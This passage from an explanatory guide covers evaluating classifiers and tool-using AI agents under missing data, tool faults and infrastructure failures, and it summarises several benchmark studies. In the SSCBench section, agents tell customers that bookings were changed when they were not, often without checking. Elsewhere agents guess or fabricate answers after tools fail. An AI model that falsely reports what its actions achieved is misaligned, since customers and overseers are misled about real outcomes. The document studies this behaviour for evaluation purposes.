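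Groenwold fitted a model with a missingness indicator to these patients and applied it to 20,000 new ones under four patterns of testing. The c-statistic in the table is the same as the AUC here, and a positive error means the predicted risks were too high on average.

| Who gets the test in use | c-statistic with indicator | Average error in predicted risk with indicator | c-statistic with multiple imputation |
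|---|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen as before | 0.699 | −0.4 points | 0.622 |
| Everyone | 0.663 | +10.4 points | 0.663 |
| A random half | 0.541 | −2.4 points | 0.663 |
| Nobody | 0.500 | −15.1 points | – |

As long as doctors choose which patients to test as before, the model with the indicator ranks patients better when some results are missing than when the data are complete, because who gets tested is related to the unrecorded risk factor. If results go missing at random, perhaps because a laboratory loses samples, the model wrongly treats untested patients as low-risk and does only slightly better than guessing. If nobody gets the test, the model predicts the same risk for every patient.

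When everyone is tested, the predicted risks are more than 10 points too high on average, so a clinic with a fixed treatment threshold would treat too many people. The model learned how test results relate to risk from patients whom doctors had chosen to test, and many of them were at high risk for reasons that the test does not measure. An evaluator who looks only at the c-statistic, which measures ranking, would see little harm.

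In the last column, multiple imputation with a random half of the tests missing scores 0.663, exactly the same as if every patient had been tested. No clinic could reach that figure, because Groenwold imputed the missing test results from the outcome, including for new patients, whose outcomes a clinic would not know. The example has no other variable from which a clinic could estimate the missing result.

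These data are artificial, so the effect sizes will not carry over to real patients. Sisk and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations. When missingness depended on the outcome, an indicator could make a model perform better than one with complete data, but it did harm if clinics later recorded every value. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, a review of such methods, warns that these models may also fail to transfer to a hospital that measures patients by different rules. Indicators brought no overall benefit in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, a simulation about falls in older people, although poor imputation of yes-or-no values may have affected that result.

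An evaluator can check this dependence as Groenwold did, by running the frozen system under several patterns of testing. After deployment, if doctors start ordering the test more or less often, the old score may no longer apply. Groenwold expects testing habits to be more stable when the model runs inside a record system than when doctors fill in a chart that lists its predictors.

### Refusing to answer

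Some inputs are present but suspect, such as a blood result far outside the range in the training data. A system can refuse to answer in these cases, or whenever its confidence is low. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defines such a system as a classifier with a confidence function g. The system gives the classifier's output for an input x if g(x) is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise withholds it. Raising τ lowers coverage, the share of cases answered, and raises the success rate among those cases if confidence is usually lower for wrong outputs than for correct ones. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among answered cases at each level of coverage.

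Jaeger and colleagues argue that evaluators should score the classifier and its confidence function together. Some confidence methods change how the classifier is trained. If such a method makes the classifier worse by adding easily detected errors, a score for error detection alone will improve. To avoid this, they recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate over all thresholds. In their tests of image classifiers, the best method overall on this measure was the simplest, which uses the classifier's highest category probability as its confidence. The average is useful for comparing methods, but a deployed system normally runs at one threshold, and its users need the coverage and success rate at that threshold.

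Refusal does not always raise the success rate among answered cases. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) tested systems in which a second classifier checks each input and can reject it. The table shows results for two classifiers that detect network attacks and use the same input checker. About a fifth of the test data came from kinds of event absent from the training data. The success rates are calculated from the published error and rejection rates.

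| | Decision tree alone | Decision tree with checker | Naive Bayes alone | Naive Bayes with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 77.8% | 100% | 77.8% |
| Wrong outputs, share of all cases | 12.3% | 2.6% | 26.9% | 25.3% |
| Correct outputs, share of all cases | 87.7% | 75.2% | 73.1% | 52.5% |
| Success rate among answered cases | 87.7% | 96.7% | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The checker removed most of the decision tree's errors, but more than half of the outputs it rejected were correct. With naive Bayes, a simple probability-based classifier, only 7% of the rejected outputs were errors, so the success rate among answered cases fell. An evaluator therefore has to test a refusal rule on the classifier it will be used with.

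Khokhar and colleagues also tried rejecting outputs whose probability was below 80%. Rejecting low-probability outputs worked best for Jaeger and colleagues' image classifiers, but here it rejected none of the decision tree's outputs, probably because a fully grown tree usually assigns a probability of 100% to one category.

### Scoring the whole system

In this invented example, a classifier receives 1,000 cases and can hand the low-confidence ones to a person. Each wrong answer, whether from the classifier or the person, carries a penalty of 10 units.

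| | No handovers | 100 handovers | 300 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong answers from the classifier | 900 / 100 | 846 / 54 | 686 / 14 |
| Success rate among answered cases | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| Correct / wrong answers from the person | – | 85 / 15 | 270 / 30 |
| Success rate of the whole system | 90.0% | 93.1% | 95.6% |
| Total cost if a handover costs 1 unit | 1,000 | 790 | 740 |
| Total cost if a handover costs 2 units | 1,000 | 890 | 1,040 |

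If c is coverage, s the classifier's success rate among answered cases and h the person's success rate among handed-over cases, then

Success rate of the whole system = c × s + (1 − c) × h.

With 300 handovers, the success rate is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 90% = 95.6%. If the system refuses and nobody takes over, h is zero and the success rate is 68.6%. This is equivalent to counting every refusal as wrong, which is the intention-to-diagnose rule from medical testing.

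The best threshold depends on the cost of a handover. At 1 unit per handover, the policy with 300 handovers has the lowest total cost. At 2 units, the policy with 100 handovers does, and the one with 300 costs more than having the classifier answer every case. The two handover policies cost the same at 1.25 units. An evaluator who looked only at the 98% success rate among answered cases would always choose the stricter threshold.

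The value of h must come from the cases that the system hands over. These are often harder than average, and the person may be missing the same blood test as the classifier. If a backup model takes over instead, the evaluator should score its answers on those cases and penalize any delay.

Refusing to classify an input can do little harm or be dangerous, depending on what happens next. In Khokhar and colleagues' examples, a car that can't identify a road sign may check its GPS data or alert the driver, and it can brake if it has enough time. An aircraft can't respond to an uncertain output by shutting down its equipment.

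Wrong answers can also have unequal costs. Riley and colleagues recommend net benefit for decisions based on predicted risk. If a doctor treats patients whose risk is at least t, then

Net benefit = correctly treated patients / all patients − needlessly treated patients / all patients × t / (1 − t).

At the 20% threshold in the heart disease example, t / (1 − t) is 0.25, so four needless treatments cancel the benefit of one correct treatment. If a system treats 150 of 1,000 patients correctly and 200 needlessly, its net benefit is 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.10. An evaluator can subtract the burden of handovers in the same units. If 100 patients need an extra appointment, and 20 such appointments cancel the benefit of one correct treatment, the net benefit falls to 0.095.

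## What changes when the model is an agent that depends on tools?

A classifier gives one output for each input, while an AI agent works on a task over many steps. The agent is usually a language model that reads the task, then repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it gives a final answer. Most of these actions are calls to tools, which are other programs such as a search engine, a database or a booking system.

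An agent takes its tools' replies as input, so a tool failure is like a sensor fault. A timeout resembles a known gap in the data, because the agent can detect that no reply came. A truncated reply resembles the loss of some sensors, and a plausible but wrong value resembles a heart-rate sensor reporting the wearer's step rate instead. But an agent can often respond to a fault before its result is scored. It can call the tool again, try another tool, check a doubtful value against a second record or tell the user that the system is down.

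For an agent, a case is normally one attempt at a task, called a run. In τ-bench, a common test for agents, a simulated customer asks to change a flight, for example, and the run succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. An agent can therefore receive several faulty replies from its tools in one run and still succeed.

### The four conditions for an agent

| Condition | What it means for an agent |
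|---|---|
| Before errors | Success rate on all tasks, with every tool working |
| Without operational failures | Success rate on only the runs in which no tool or supporting system failed |
| After injection | Success rate when the evaluator makes tools fail on purpose |
| Under realistic dropouts | Success rate when tools fail as often, for as long and in the same combinations as in use |

An agent partly determines its own exposure to failures, because every extra tool call is another chance of one, whereas a classifier that reads sensors has no influence on whether a dropout occurs. Suppose that 2% of calls fail independently, that half of the tasks take 5 calls and the other half take 40, and that with working tools the agent succeeds on 90% of the short tasks and 50% of the long ones. Its overall success rate with working tools is then 70%. 90% of the short runs have no failed calls,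 compared with 45% of the long ones, so the runs without a failure are mostly short. Their success rate is 76.8%, and the 6.8-point difference is entirely a selection effect.

Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times. Where they could, they set the temperature to zero, which makes a language model choose its most likely next word. The agents still sometimes solved a task in one run and failed it in another. Comparing one run with a fault to one without is therefore not enough to show what the fault did. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving a task, in 21% of such pairs (0.7 × 0.3) it will succeed without the fault and fail with it, even if the fault has no effect. The evaluator has to run each task several times in each condition and compare the success rates.

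Unlike a sensor, a tool can also change the world outside the agent. If a booking system's reply goes missing, the agent can't tell whether the system made the booking, and trying again may book twice. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted the software that carries out an agent's actions and then let it resume or repeat the request. In 200 such tests, simpler versions of the software repeated completed actions 117 times, and the full version never did. The full version gives each action a permanent identifier, logs it, and checks the target system after a crash to find out what happened. When Xu switched off that last check, the software still repeated nothing, but in all 100 tests where the crash came after the action, it could not determine whether the action had taken place. Evaluators should therefore score the state of the target system, because the agent's account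 of its actions may be wrong.

### A fault rate of 20% that leaves 2%

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing, files and code, and they used the 165 in its validation set. From τ-bench, they used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors such as wrong expected answers in the other 24. Their measure is

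Fault robustness = accuracy with injected faults / accuracy without them, or 1 if the ratio is higher than 1.

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% and one that falls from 40% to 36% both score 0.9, so the score should be reported with the accuracy. Because scores are capped at 1, chance can push them below 1 but not above it, so an agent that the faults don't affect will average slightly below 1.

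Most models had a fault robustness close to 1. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, two entries in the project's online results, both report 1.000, although the models' accuracies are 79.5% and 60.3% respectively. Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers a much older and smaller model, reports a fault robustness of 0.806 and an accuracy of 42.3%. This implies an accuracy of about 34% with faults, a drop of about two tasks out of 26.

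Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the models handle technical failures gracefully but remain sensitive to how a request is worded. The finding about technical failures depends heavily on how the injector works. It selects 20% of tool calls for a fault, and 90% of those faults are open failures: timeouts, server errors, rate-limit refusals and network errors. The other 10% are truncated, malformed or empty replies, so no fault returns a plausible but wrong value.

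Before a fault reaches the agent, however, the injector allows up to three retries, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A call therefore fails for good with probability

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021, or 2.1%.

In a run with ten calls, the chance of at least one lasting failure is 1 − 0.979¹⁰, or about 19%. Without the retries, it would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. So at a nominal fault rate of 20%, about four in five ten-call runs have no lasting failure.

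The paper describes the agent as retrying failed calls, but in its pseudocode the software around the tool retries them. If the code runs as printed, a fault that clears within three attempts never reaches the model, which receives the normal reply at most 0.3 seconds late. If all three attempts fail, the agent can call the tool again, and the new call also has only a 2.1% chance of failing. High scores in this test are therefore weak evidence that the models cope well with failing tools.

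Retries belong in the test if the deployed agent will have the same ones. They are then a fallback, like imputation in a clinical model, and the evaluator should score the agent and its retries together. But the report should give the failure rate both before and after retries, since another team may deploy the same model without them.

The effective rate doesn't show whether failures are scattered or continuous, which can greatly change the damage they do, as it can with sensors. Suppose 2.1% of calls fail because a server is down throughout 2.1% of runs. The average failure rate is the same as before, but the chance that a ten-call run has at least one failed call drops from 19% to 2.1%, and retrying doesn't help in those runs.

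### The same label on a harsher test

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) also tests agents at a fault level labelled 0.2, but the label means something different there. Its settings inject a fault into 17.5% of calls, and the injector passes an error message straight to the agent, which must decide whether to retry. The agent therefore meets faults about eight times as often as one that sees only the lasting failures, which affect 2.1% of calls. A run with five calls has a 62% chance of at least one fault.

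ReliabilityBench has 20 tasks in calendar management, travel, customer support and online shopping, and software checks whether each run reached the right final state. Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. Each combination of model and design ran every task in three wordings, with and without faults, and did so twice, for 960 runs. Another 320 runs, each with a single type of fault, brought the total to 1,280.

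Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts alone, 78 with partial replies, 77 with a mixture of faults and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, and reports that agents sometimes gave up instead of waiting and retrying. That weakness is plausible, but only four runs separate the best result from the worst. The agent designs differed a little more. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%), so Reflexion's extra reflection step brought no visible benefit.

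Rewording the tasks lowered success more than these faults did. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the most heavily altered wording. Both figures combine runs with and without faults. This agrees with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that wording separates models more than tool failures do. However, Gupta also reports that faults lowered success by 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion. These losses are hard to reconcile with the 77 successes in 80 runs under mixed faults, since that rate of 96.25% can be at most 3.75 points below the rate without faults. The larger losses may include the reworded tasks, in which case faults and unfamiliar wording do more harm together than either does alone.

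### Faults taken from incident reports

In both of these tests, the researchers chose the mixture of faults themselves. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (October 2026), Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues based the mixture on reports of real problems. They collected discussions of bugs and fixes from 1,774 public code repositories for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model sorted 57,240 discussions by the kind of failure and how long it lasted. About 13,800 described a failure clearly enough to use.

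Of these failures, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed replies with no sign of an error, and 10% were delays or missing replies. Most (91%) were permanent, 8% were intermittent, and fewer than 1% cleared after a single call.

The experiment ran every combination of 25 tasks, two models, three agent programs and three conditions three times, for 1,350 runs. In the first condition, the agent called its tools directly. In the second, the injector sat between the agent and its tools but passed every message on unchanged, which is the check at severity zero. In the third, the injector injected faults drawn from the mixture. Scores were similar in the first two conditions.

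A second language model graded each completed run from 0 to 10, and runs that did not finish got 0. Faults lowered the average grade from 8.08 to 3.23, a fall of 60%, but the share of runs that finished fell only from 98% to 93%. Most agents finished with poor answers, so an evaluator who counted only completed runs would have missed nearly all of the drop in quality.

This test and the Princeton study require different abilities, so this result does not contradict the near-perfect robustness found there. In this test, the injector usually selected a permanent fault at the first call, which then affected every later call to every tool in the run. Retrying could not help, so the agent could only answer from memory, admit failure or make something up. In the sample of reasoning that the researchers examined, the model never worked out that a fault was permanent. It guessed that it had used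 the wrong parameters and tried again, in one run 12 times in a row.

Iannillo and colleagues state that their mixture reflects how often people report each kind of failure, not how often it happens. Someone whose tool times out once and then works is unlikely to write a bug report, so permanent faults are probably far too common in the mixture. The researchers rightly call it a stress test. The score of 3.23 was measured with failures injected into nearly every run. If tools failed this way in 2% of deployed runs, and those runs were otherwise ordinary, the average score would fall only from 8.08 to about 7.98.

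To measure a score under realistic dropouts, an evaluator would need logs of tool calls from deployed agents, including the calls that succeeded. Replaying such a log is harder than replaying gaps in sensor data. The agent under test will not make the same calls as the agent in the log, so it would make little sense to fail its seventh call because the seventh call in the log failed. The evaluator could instead make each tool fail at the same times as in the log. For example, a flight search tool could be down from the third minute to the fifth for every agent tested.

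### Does a larger model cope better?

Iannillo and colleagues state in their paper's title that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance". They compared two versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model family, one with 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 120 billion. Under faults, the larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score. It also finished 91.1% of its runs under faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, although about half of that gap already existed without faults and the rest could be chance.

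The finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimated difference between the two models in the share of the score retained was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. The average score under faults was only about 40% of the fault-free average, so either model could have a large advantage within that interval. The models also performed almost equally well without faults, scoring 8.37 and 8.13 on completed runs, so comparing them can't show much about whether greater ability helps. Greater ability would not let a model read a database through a connection that never works.

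The larger model did meet more faults, an average of 4.6 per run compared with 3.9. This is another example of the exposure problem, where two agents with the same fault settings can receive different numbers of faults. In 55 of the 450 runs with the injector switched on (12%), no fault occurred. The agent made no tool call in 29 of these, and in the other 26 the injector had drawn an occasional fault that never struck. Leaving these runs out increases the measured fall from 60% to 67%. The main analysis sensibly includes them, because whether an agent calls a tool is part of its behaviour, and dropping the runs without calls would mean comparing different kinds of run.

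Some runs without tool calls also reveal a grading problem. One agent, asked to convert units with a conversion tool, did every calculation from memory. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Doing arithmetic from memory may be harmless, but an agent that invents today's exchange rate could get a similar score from a grader that can't check the rate. When the researchers gave no credit for answers with such poor tool use, the drop in task fulfilment increased from 58% to 63%.

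### Could the agent have known?

When an evaluator injects a fault into a classifier test, the evaluator knows what information the classifier had, because the evaluator supplied it. An agent gathers much of its information itself. If it fails after receiving a false value, it may have had no way to discover the error, it may not have checked, or it may have found the correct value and ignored it. These failures need different fixes, but each lowers the success rate by the same amount.

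In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate them. They injected four kinds of false information into τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, in 1,191 runs with five models. To exclude faults that no agent could have detected, they confirmed before admitting each case that an agent could find contrary evidence with its normal tools before it first needed the false value. For each run, they recorded when the agent first used the affected information and when, if ever, the contrary evidence appeared in its context.

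In one kind of fault, the agent asks the airline system to change a booking, and the system replies that the change succeeded but leaves the booking as it was. An agent that looks the booking up again will see this. In the main analysis of 141 such runs, agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 (72%), for example by telling the customer that the new flight was booked. Only 17 of those 101 agents had seen the unchanged booking before they relied on the confirmation. Another 27 saw it afterwards, and 57 never looked. The 72% is therefore not the rate at which agents ignore evidence.

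The models differed widely in whether they checked the booking. GPT-5.6 Luna saw in time that the booking was unchanged in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false confirmation in only one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the unchanged booking and relied on the confirmation in all 30 of its runs. The test therefore shows that DeepSeek did not look for contrary evidence, but not how it would treat such evidence if it saw it.

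Whether agents reread the booking depended on the tools as well as the model. In another experiment, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread it. Agents then did so in only 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and always too late. They relied on the false confirmation in all 115 runs, up from 76. A developer could therefore prevent many of these failures by changing the tool's reply, without changing the model.

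For another of the four faults, He and colleagues changed the date of a return flight so that it fell before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same reply, so every agent could see the contradiction from the start. In all 149 runs, the agent used the false date anyway. The agents neglected evidence they already had, and a retry or a second lookup would not necessarily have helped.

By the end, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged booking too late no longer stood by the false confirmation, but 14 of the 17 that had seen it in time still stood by it. He and colleagues therefore distinguish preventing an error, revising a belief and repairing the consequences. An agent that corrects itself in its last message has revised its belief, but the customer may already have cancelled a hotel.

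In these experiments, He and colleagues injected faults only into tasks that a model had first solved without them, so each model faced a somewhat different set and the results are not success rates over all tasks. This suits a study of how agents respond to faults, but an overall success rate has to include the tasks that the agent fails even without an injected fault. It also has to count failures that no agent could have avoided, because the customer's flight is wrong whether or not the agent could have prevented it.

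### When the test computer fails

Agent tests can also suffer failures that nobody injected. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents type commands into a computer to solve tasks such as compiling a program or fitting a statistical model. Each run has its own container, a closed-off part of a larger machine with a fixed share of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores did not match the official ones, and that container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability, caused up to 6% of tasks to fail.

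The cause was the memory limit. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory for each task, and Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The official test used a more lenient system. Anthropic then ran the same model on the same tasks with six different limits, from the strict one to no limit.

| Limit | Runs with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
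|---|---|---|
| Strict (the recommended amount) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | About 6 points higher |

Fewer crashes can explain only part of the agent's 6-point gain in success, even though infrastructure errors fell by 5.3 points. Tripling the limit (middle row) removed most of the errors but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Removing the limit prevented errors in only another 1.6% of runs, yet success rose by almost 4 points. Even if all of those runs had succeeded, more than 2 points of that rise would remain unexplained.

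Anthropic attributes the rest to the agent's choice of methods. In one task, some models begin by installing a large set of statistical software, which uses up a small container's memory before they start writing the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. More memory mainly makes the test more stable up to about three times the recommended amount, and makes it easier beyond that. In a similar experiment on SWE-bench, a set of software repair problems that need less memory, scores differed by only 1.5 points between the recommended amount and five times as much.

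### Exclude, rerun or count?

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs under the strict limit. Infrastructure errors end 58 of them, and 600 of the other 942 succeed. Counting the 58 as failures gives a success rate of 60.0%. Excluding them gives 63.7%, which is right only if the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the rest. If only a tenth of them would have succeeded, as Anthropic's results make plausible, a fair rerun of all 58 would add about six successes and give 60.6%. Excluding the crashed runs would then be less accurate than counting them all as failures. Medical researchers make the same assumption about unreadable scans when they exclude them, but here there is direct evidence against it.

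Whether to rerun a failed run should depend on the cause. If a power cut in the data centre ends a run, the failure does not reflect the agent's performance, and a rerun recovers the missing result. The evaluator has to restore the task to its starting state first, or the agent may find files left over from the earlier run. If the agent exhausted its memory, a rerun under the same limit will often crash again, and a rerun with more memory is a different test. If the deployed agent will have the same limit, the crash should count as a normal failure.

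Evaluators must also decide whether to rerun a failed run from its logged error, never from its result. An agent that succeeds in 60% of runs would reach 84% if the evaluator reran every failure once (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6). Evaluators can slip into this practice during long experiments. Iannillo and colleagues completed theirs in five rounds, each of which repeated runs that had failed because of faulty settings or timeouts, and they allowed more time from the third round on. Those later rounds barely changed the fault-free scores, because they supplied only 25 of the 900 fault-free runs in the final results, and 21 of those 25 still did not finish. With a less stable system, the same procedure could noticeably raise the baseline.

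A score that describes the service in use should count every failure a user would meet, including crashes the model didn't cause. If the product automatically restarts a crashed run, the evaluator should let it do so and score the final result, along with the extra time and any action the agent carried out twice. Crashes on the test computer are a poor guide to how often the service will crash in use. Anthropic's 5.8% came from one setting on one cluster of machines, and a customer's system may fail much more or less often.

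## How certain are the numbers, and what should be reported?

A measured success rate is an estimate, because a different set of test cases would have given a slightly different figure. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The interval's width depends on the number of cases, whether the evaluator compares the same cases with and without the fault, and whether failures come singly or in long episodes.

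### The same cases before and after

Suppose that an evaluator runs a classifier on 1,000 independent cases, injects a fault into each and runs the classifier again.

| | Right after injection | Wrong after injection |
|---|---|---|
| Right before injection | 850 | 70 |
| Wrong before injection | 20 | 60 |

The success rate falls from 92% to 87%. The interval for this fall can be found by giving each case a value of 1 if the fault turned a right output into a wrong one (70 cases), −1 if it did the reverse (20 cases) and 0 otherwise. The average value is (70 − 20) / 1,000 = 0.05, the 5-point fall. The average of the squared values is 90 / 1,000 = 0.09, so the variance is 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the average, is √(0.0875 / 1,000), or 0.94 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, from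 3.2 to 6.8 points.

Another evaluator might test the intact inputs on one sample of 1,000 cases and the faulty inputs on a separate sample of 1,000, and also find 92% and 87%. The standard error is then

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000) = 1.37 points,

and the interval runs from 2.3 to 7.7. By chance, one sample may contain more difficult cases than the other, which cannot happen when both runs use the same cases. To match the precision of the paired test, the second evaluator would need about 2,130 cases in each sample, or more than four times as many labelled cases in total.

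When the loss is smaller, the evaluator may detect it only by pairing. If the fault turns 30 right outputs into wrong ones and 10 wrong outputs into right ones, success falls by 2.0 points, with a paired interval of 0.8 to 3.2. Two separate samples with success rates of 92% and 90% give an interval of −0.5 to 4.5, which includes zero, so the fault might have done no harm.

Pairing helps less if the fault changes many outputs in both directions. With success rates of 92% and 87%, pairing narrows the interval as long as fewer than 189 of the 1,000 cases switch between right and wrong. An evaluator can pair each case's scores from before and after error injection, but cannot pair windows that had a dropout during use with windows that did not, because these are separate groups of cases.

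The paired interval accounts for random variation in which cases were chosen, but not in which faults were injected. An evaluator who draws the faults at random should therefore repeat the injection with several seeds and average the results for each case. A window that is classified correctly before injection and under three of five draws has an average drop of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Averaging still leaves 1,000 values, one per case. Treating the 5,000 runs as independent cases could make the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

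### Failures that come in episodes

A flat battery or loose strap affects many windows in a row, and the classifier tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong. The second window of such an episode therefore adds less information than a window from a new one. Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of windows per episode and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two windows in the same episode. If ρ is 0, the windows are independent. If ρ is 1, every window in an episode has the same outcome.

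Twenty dropouts of 50 windows each give 1,000 windows. With a correlation of 0.5 within each dropout, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 windows give about as much information as 1,000 / 25.5 ≈ 39 independent ones. If the classifier is right in 70% of them, an evaluator who treats the windows as independent would calculate an interval of 67% to 73%. The correct interval is about five times as wide, from 56% to 84%.

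Recording more windows from the same dropouts barely increases the effective number of independent windows. With 500 windows per dropout and the same correlation, the 10,000 windows are equivalent to 40 independent ones. Recording 20 more dropouts of the original length would double the original effective number, to 78.

The evaluator rarely knows the correlation in advance, but bootstrapping whole episodes avoids the need to estimate it. The evaluator draws 20 episodes from the 20 recorded ones, allowing repeats, calculates the success rate, and does this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each drawn episode includes all its windows, which preserves their correlation. With only 20 episodes, the interval still tends to be slightly too narrow. For a paired comparison, the evaluator resamples the changes in each episode the same way.

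The evaluator should resample the largest unit that results have in common. If the 20 dropouts came from five people, the evaluator should resample people. Fan and colleagues held out only one person from PAMAP2 for their final test, so their test results cannot show how much the score varies between people. Likewise, if an AI agent runs each of 26 tasks five times, the evaluator should resample tasks, because the 130 runs are not independent.

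With clustered data, the evaluator must also choose what to average. EC57, the US standard for testing heart-monitor software (AAMI, *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement*, 1998), distinguishes two kinds of summary. A gross statistic gives every heartbeat or other event equal weight, and an average statistic gives every recording equal weight. In the standard's made-up sample report, five of the recordings contain pairs of abnormal beats, and the program finds 0 of 1, 1 of 2, 41 of 49, 0 of 1 and 2 of 4. The gross sensitivity is 44 of 57, or 77%, while the average of the five sensitivities is 37%. If the program had found the only pair in the fourth recording, the average would have risen by 20 points and the gross figure by less than two.

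Because single errors can move the average so much, AAMI specifies gross statistics for most of its requirements. But a gross figure can depend mainly on one patient, as it does here. AAMI therefore also requires results for each recording, and notes that a narrow spread between recordings justifies more confidence in the results for the next patient. It describes the bootstrap as a way to calculate confidence limits from these per-recording results, which rarely follow a bell curve.

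### Weighting each failure by how often it occurs

An evaluator who has measured the success rate under several kinds of failure can combine the results into one score under realistic dropouts:

Score in use = p₀s₀ + p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

Here p₀ is the share of cases without a failure and s₀ is the success rate in them. The other terms contain the share and success rate for each kind of failure. The shares must add up to 100%, so two failures that occur together need their own term. As in the earlier example of 10,000 cases, each success rate must describe the cases that the failure affects in use.

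The figures in the next table are invented, and the ± values are half the width of a 95% interval.

| Input in use | Share of windows | Success rate | Contribution to the score | Contribution to its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 95% | 93% ± 1 | 88.35 points | 0.95 points |
| Short radio gap | 4% | 88% ± 3 | 3.52 points | 0.12 points |
| One node's battery flat | 1% | 40% ± 22 | 0.40 points | 0.22 points |

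The score in use is 92.3%. If the three estimates are independent, their uncertainties combine as √(0.95² + 0.12² + 0.22²), which gives ±1.0 percentage points. The classifier's success rate with a flat battery is very uncertain, but this barely affects the total because only one window in a hundred has that failure.

Uncertainty about the share of flat-battery windows matters more here. Suppose the 1% comes from 1,000 independent days of use, in which the battery was flat all day on 10 days. The 95% interval for the share is then about 0.5% to 1.8%. Every extra percentage point of flat-battery windows lowers the score by 0.53 points, because success in 1% of the windows falls from 93% to 40%. This uncertainty alone means the score could be anywhere from 91.8% to 92.5%.

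A failure that never appeared in the records can still occur. If its true rate were 0.3% a day, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent days would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Three divided by the number of days is therefore a reasonable upper limit on the daily rate of an unseen failure. At that limit, even a failure that made the classifier wrong every time would lower the score by at most about 0.3 percentage points. With only 100 days of records, the limit is 3% and the score could fall by almost 3 percentage points.

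The evaluator should publish the separate rows as well as the total, because the total is a poor guide for someone whose battery is flat. Readers can then also insert their own frequencies. A clinic with old devices might have flat batteries in 10% of windows and no failure in 86%, which gives a score of 87.5%. The uncertainty in the 40% figure for flat batteries would then matter ten times as much, adding ±2.2 points, so the clinic would have good reason to test more flat batteries before relying on the total.

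### What to put in the report

A reader can interpret a success rate only if the report also states how the evaluator measured it. The table below does this for a hypothetical device that warns its wearer of stairs. Forty people wore a sensor on each shin, and the evaluator labelled 50 one-second windows of data from each person. The radio link lost data in 200 of the 2,000 windows, but the sensors kept local copies, so the evaluator also had the intact inputs.

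| | Before errors | Without operational failures | After injection | Under realistic dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One-second window | One-second window | One-second window | One-second window |
| Cases | 2,000 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cases excluded, and why | None | 200 with radio losses | None | None |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Rule for no output | Counts as wrong | Counts as wrong | Counts as wrong | Counts as wrong |
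| Fault model | None; local copies used | None | One shin sensor per person, drawn at random, sends nothing | Radio losses as recorded |
| Severity | – | – | Whole recording | As recorded; 10% of windows affected |
| Seeds | – | – | 1 to 5, results averaged | – |
| Fallback | Not needed | Not needed | Smaller model for the remaining sensor | Smaller model; no output if both sensors are silent |
| Success rate | 93.0% | 94.0% | 76.0% | 90.0% |
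| 95% interval | 90.9–95.1% | 92.0–96.0% | 72.5–79.5% | 87.6–92.4% |

The intervals assume a correlation of 0.05 between windows from the same person. With 50 windows per person, even this small correlation makes the intervals almost twice as wide as they would be if the windows were independent.

Radio dropouts clearly lowered the score, even though the intervals for the first and last conditions overlap. In the paired comparison, dropouts turned 64 right outputs into wrong or absent ones and 4 wrong outputs into right ones, a fall of 3.0 points. The 95% interval for this fall is 1.5 to 4.5 points if these changes are correlated within people to the same degree. Because overlapping intervals can hide such a difference, the report should give an interval for the difference as well as for each score.

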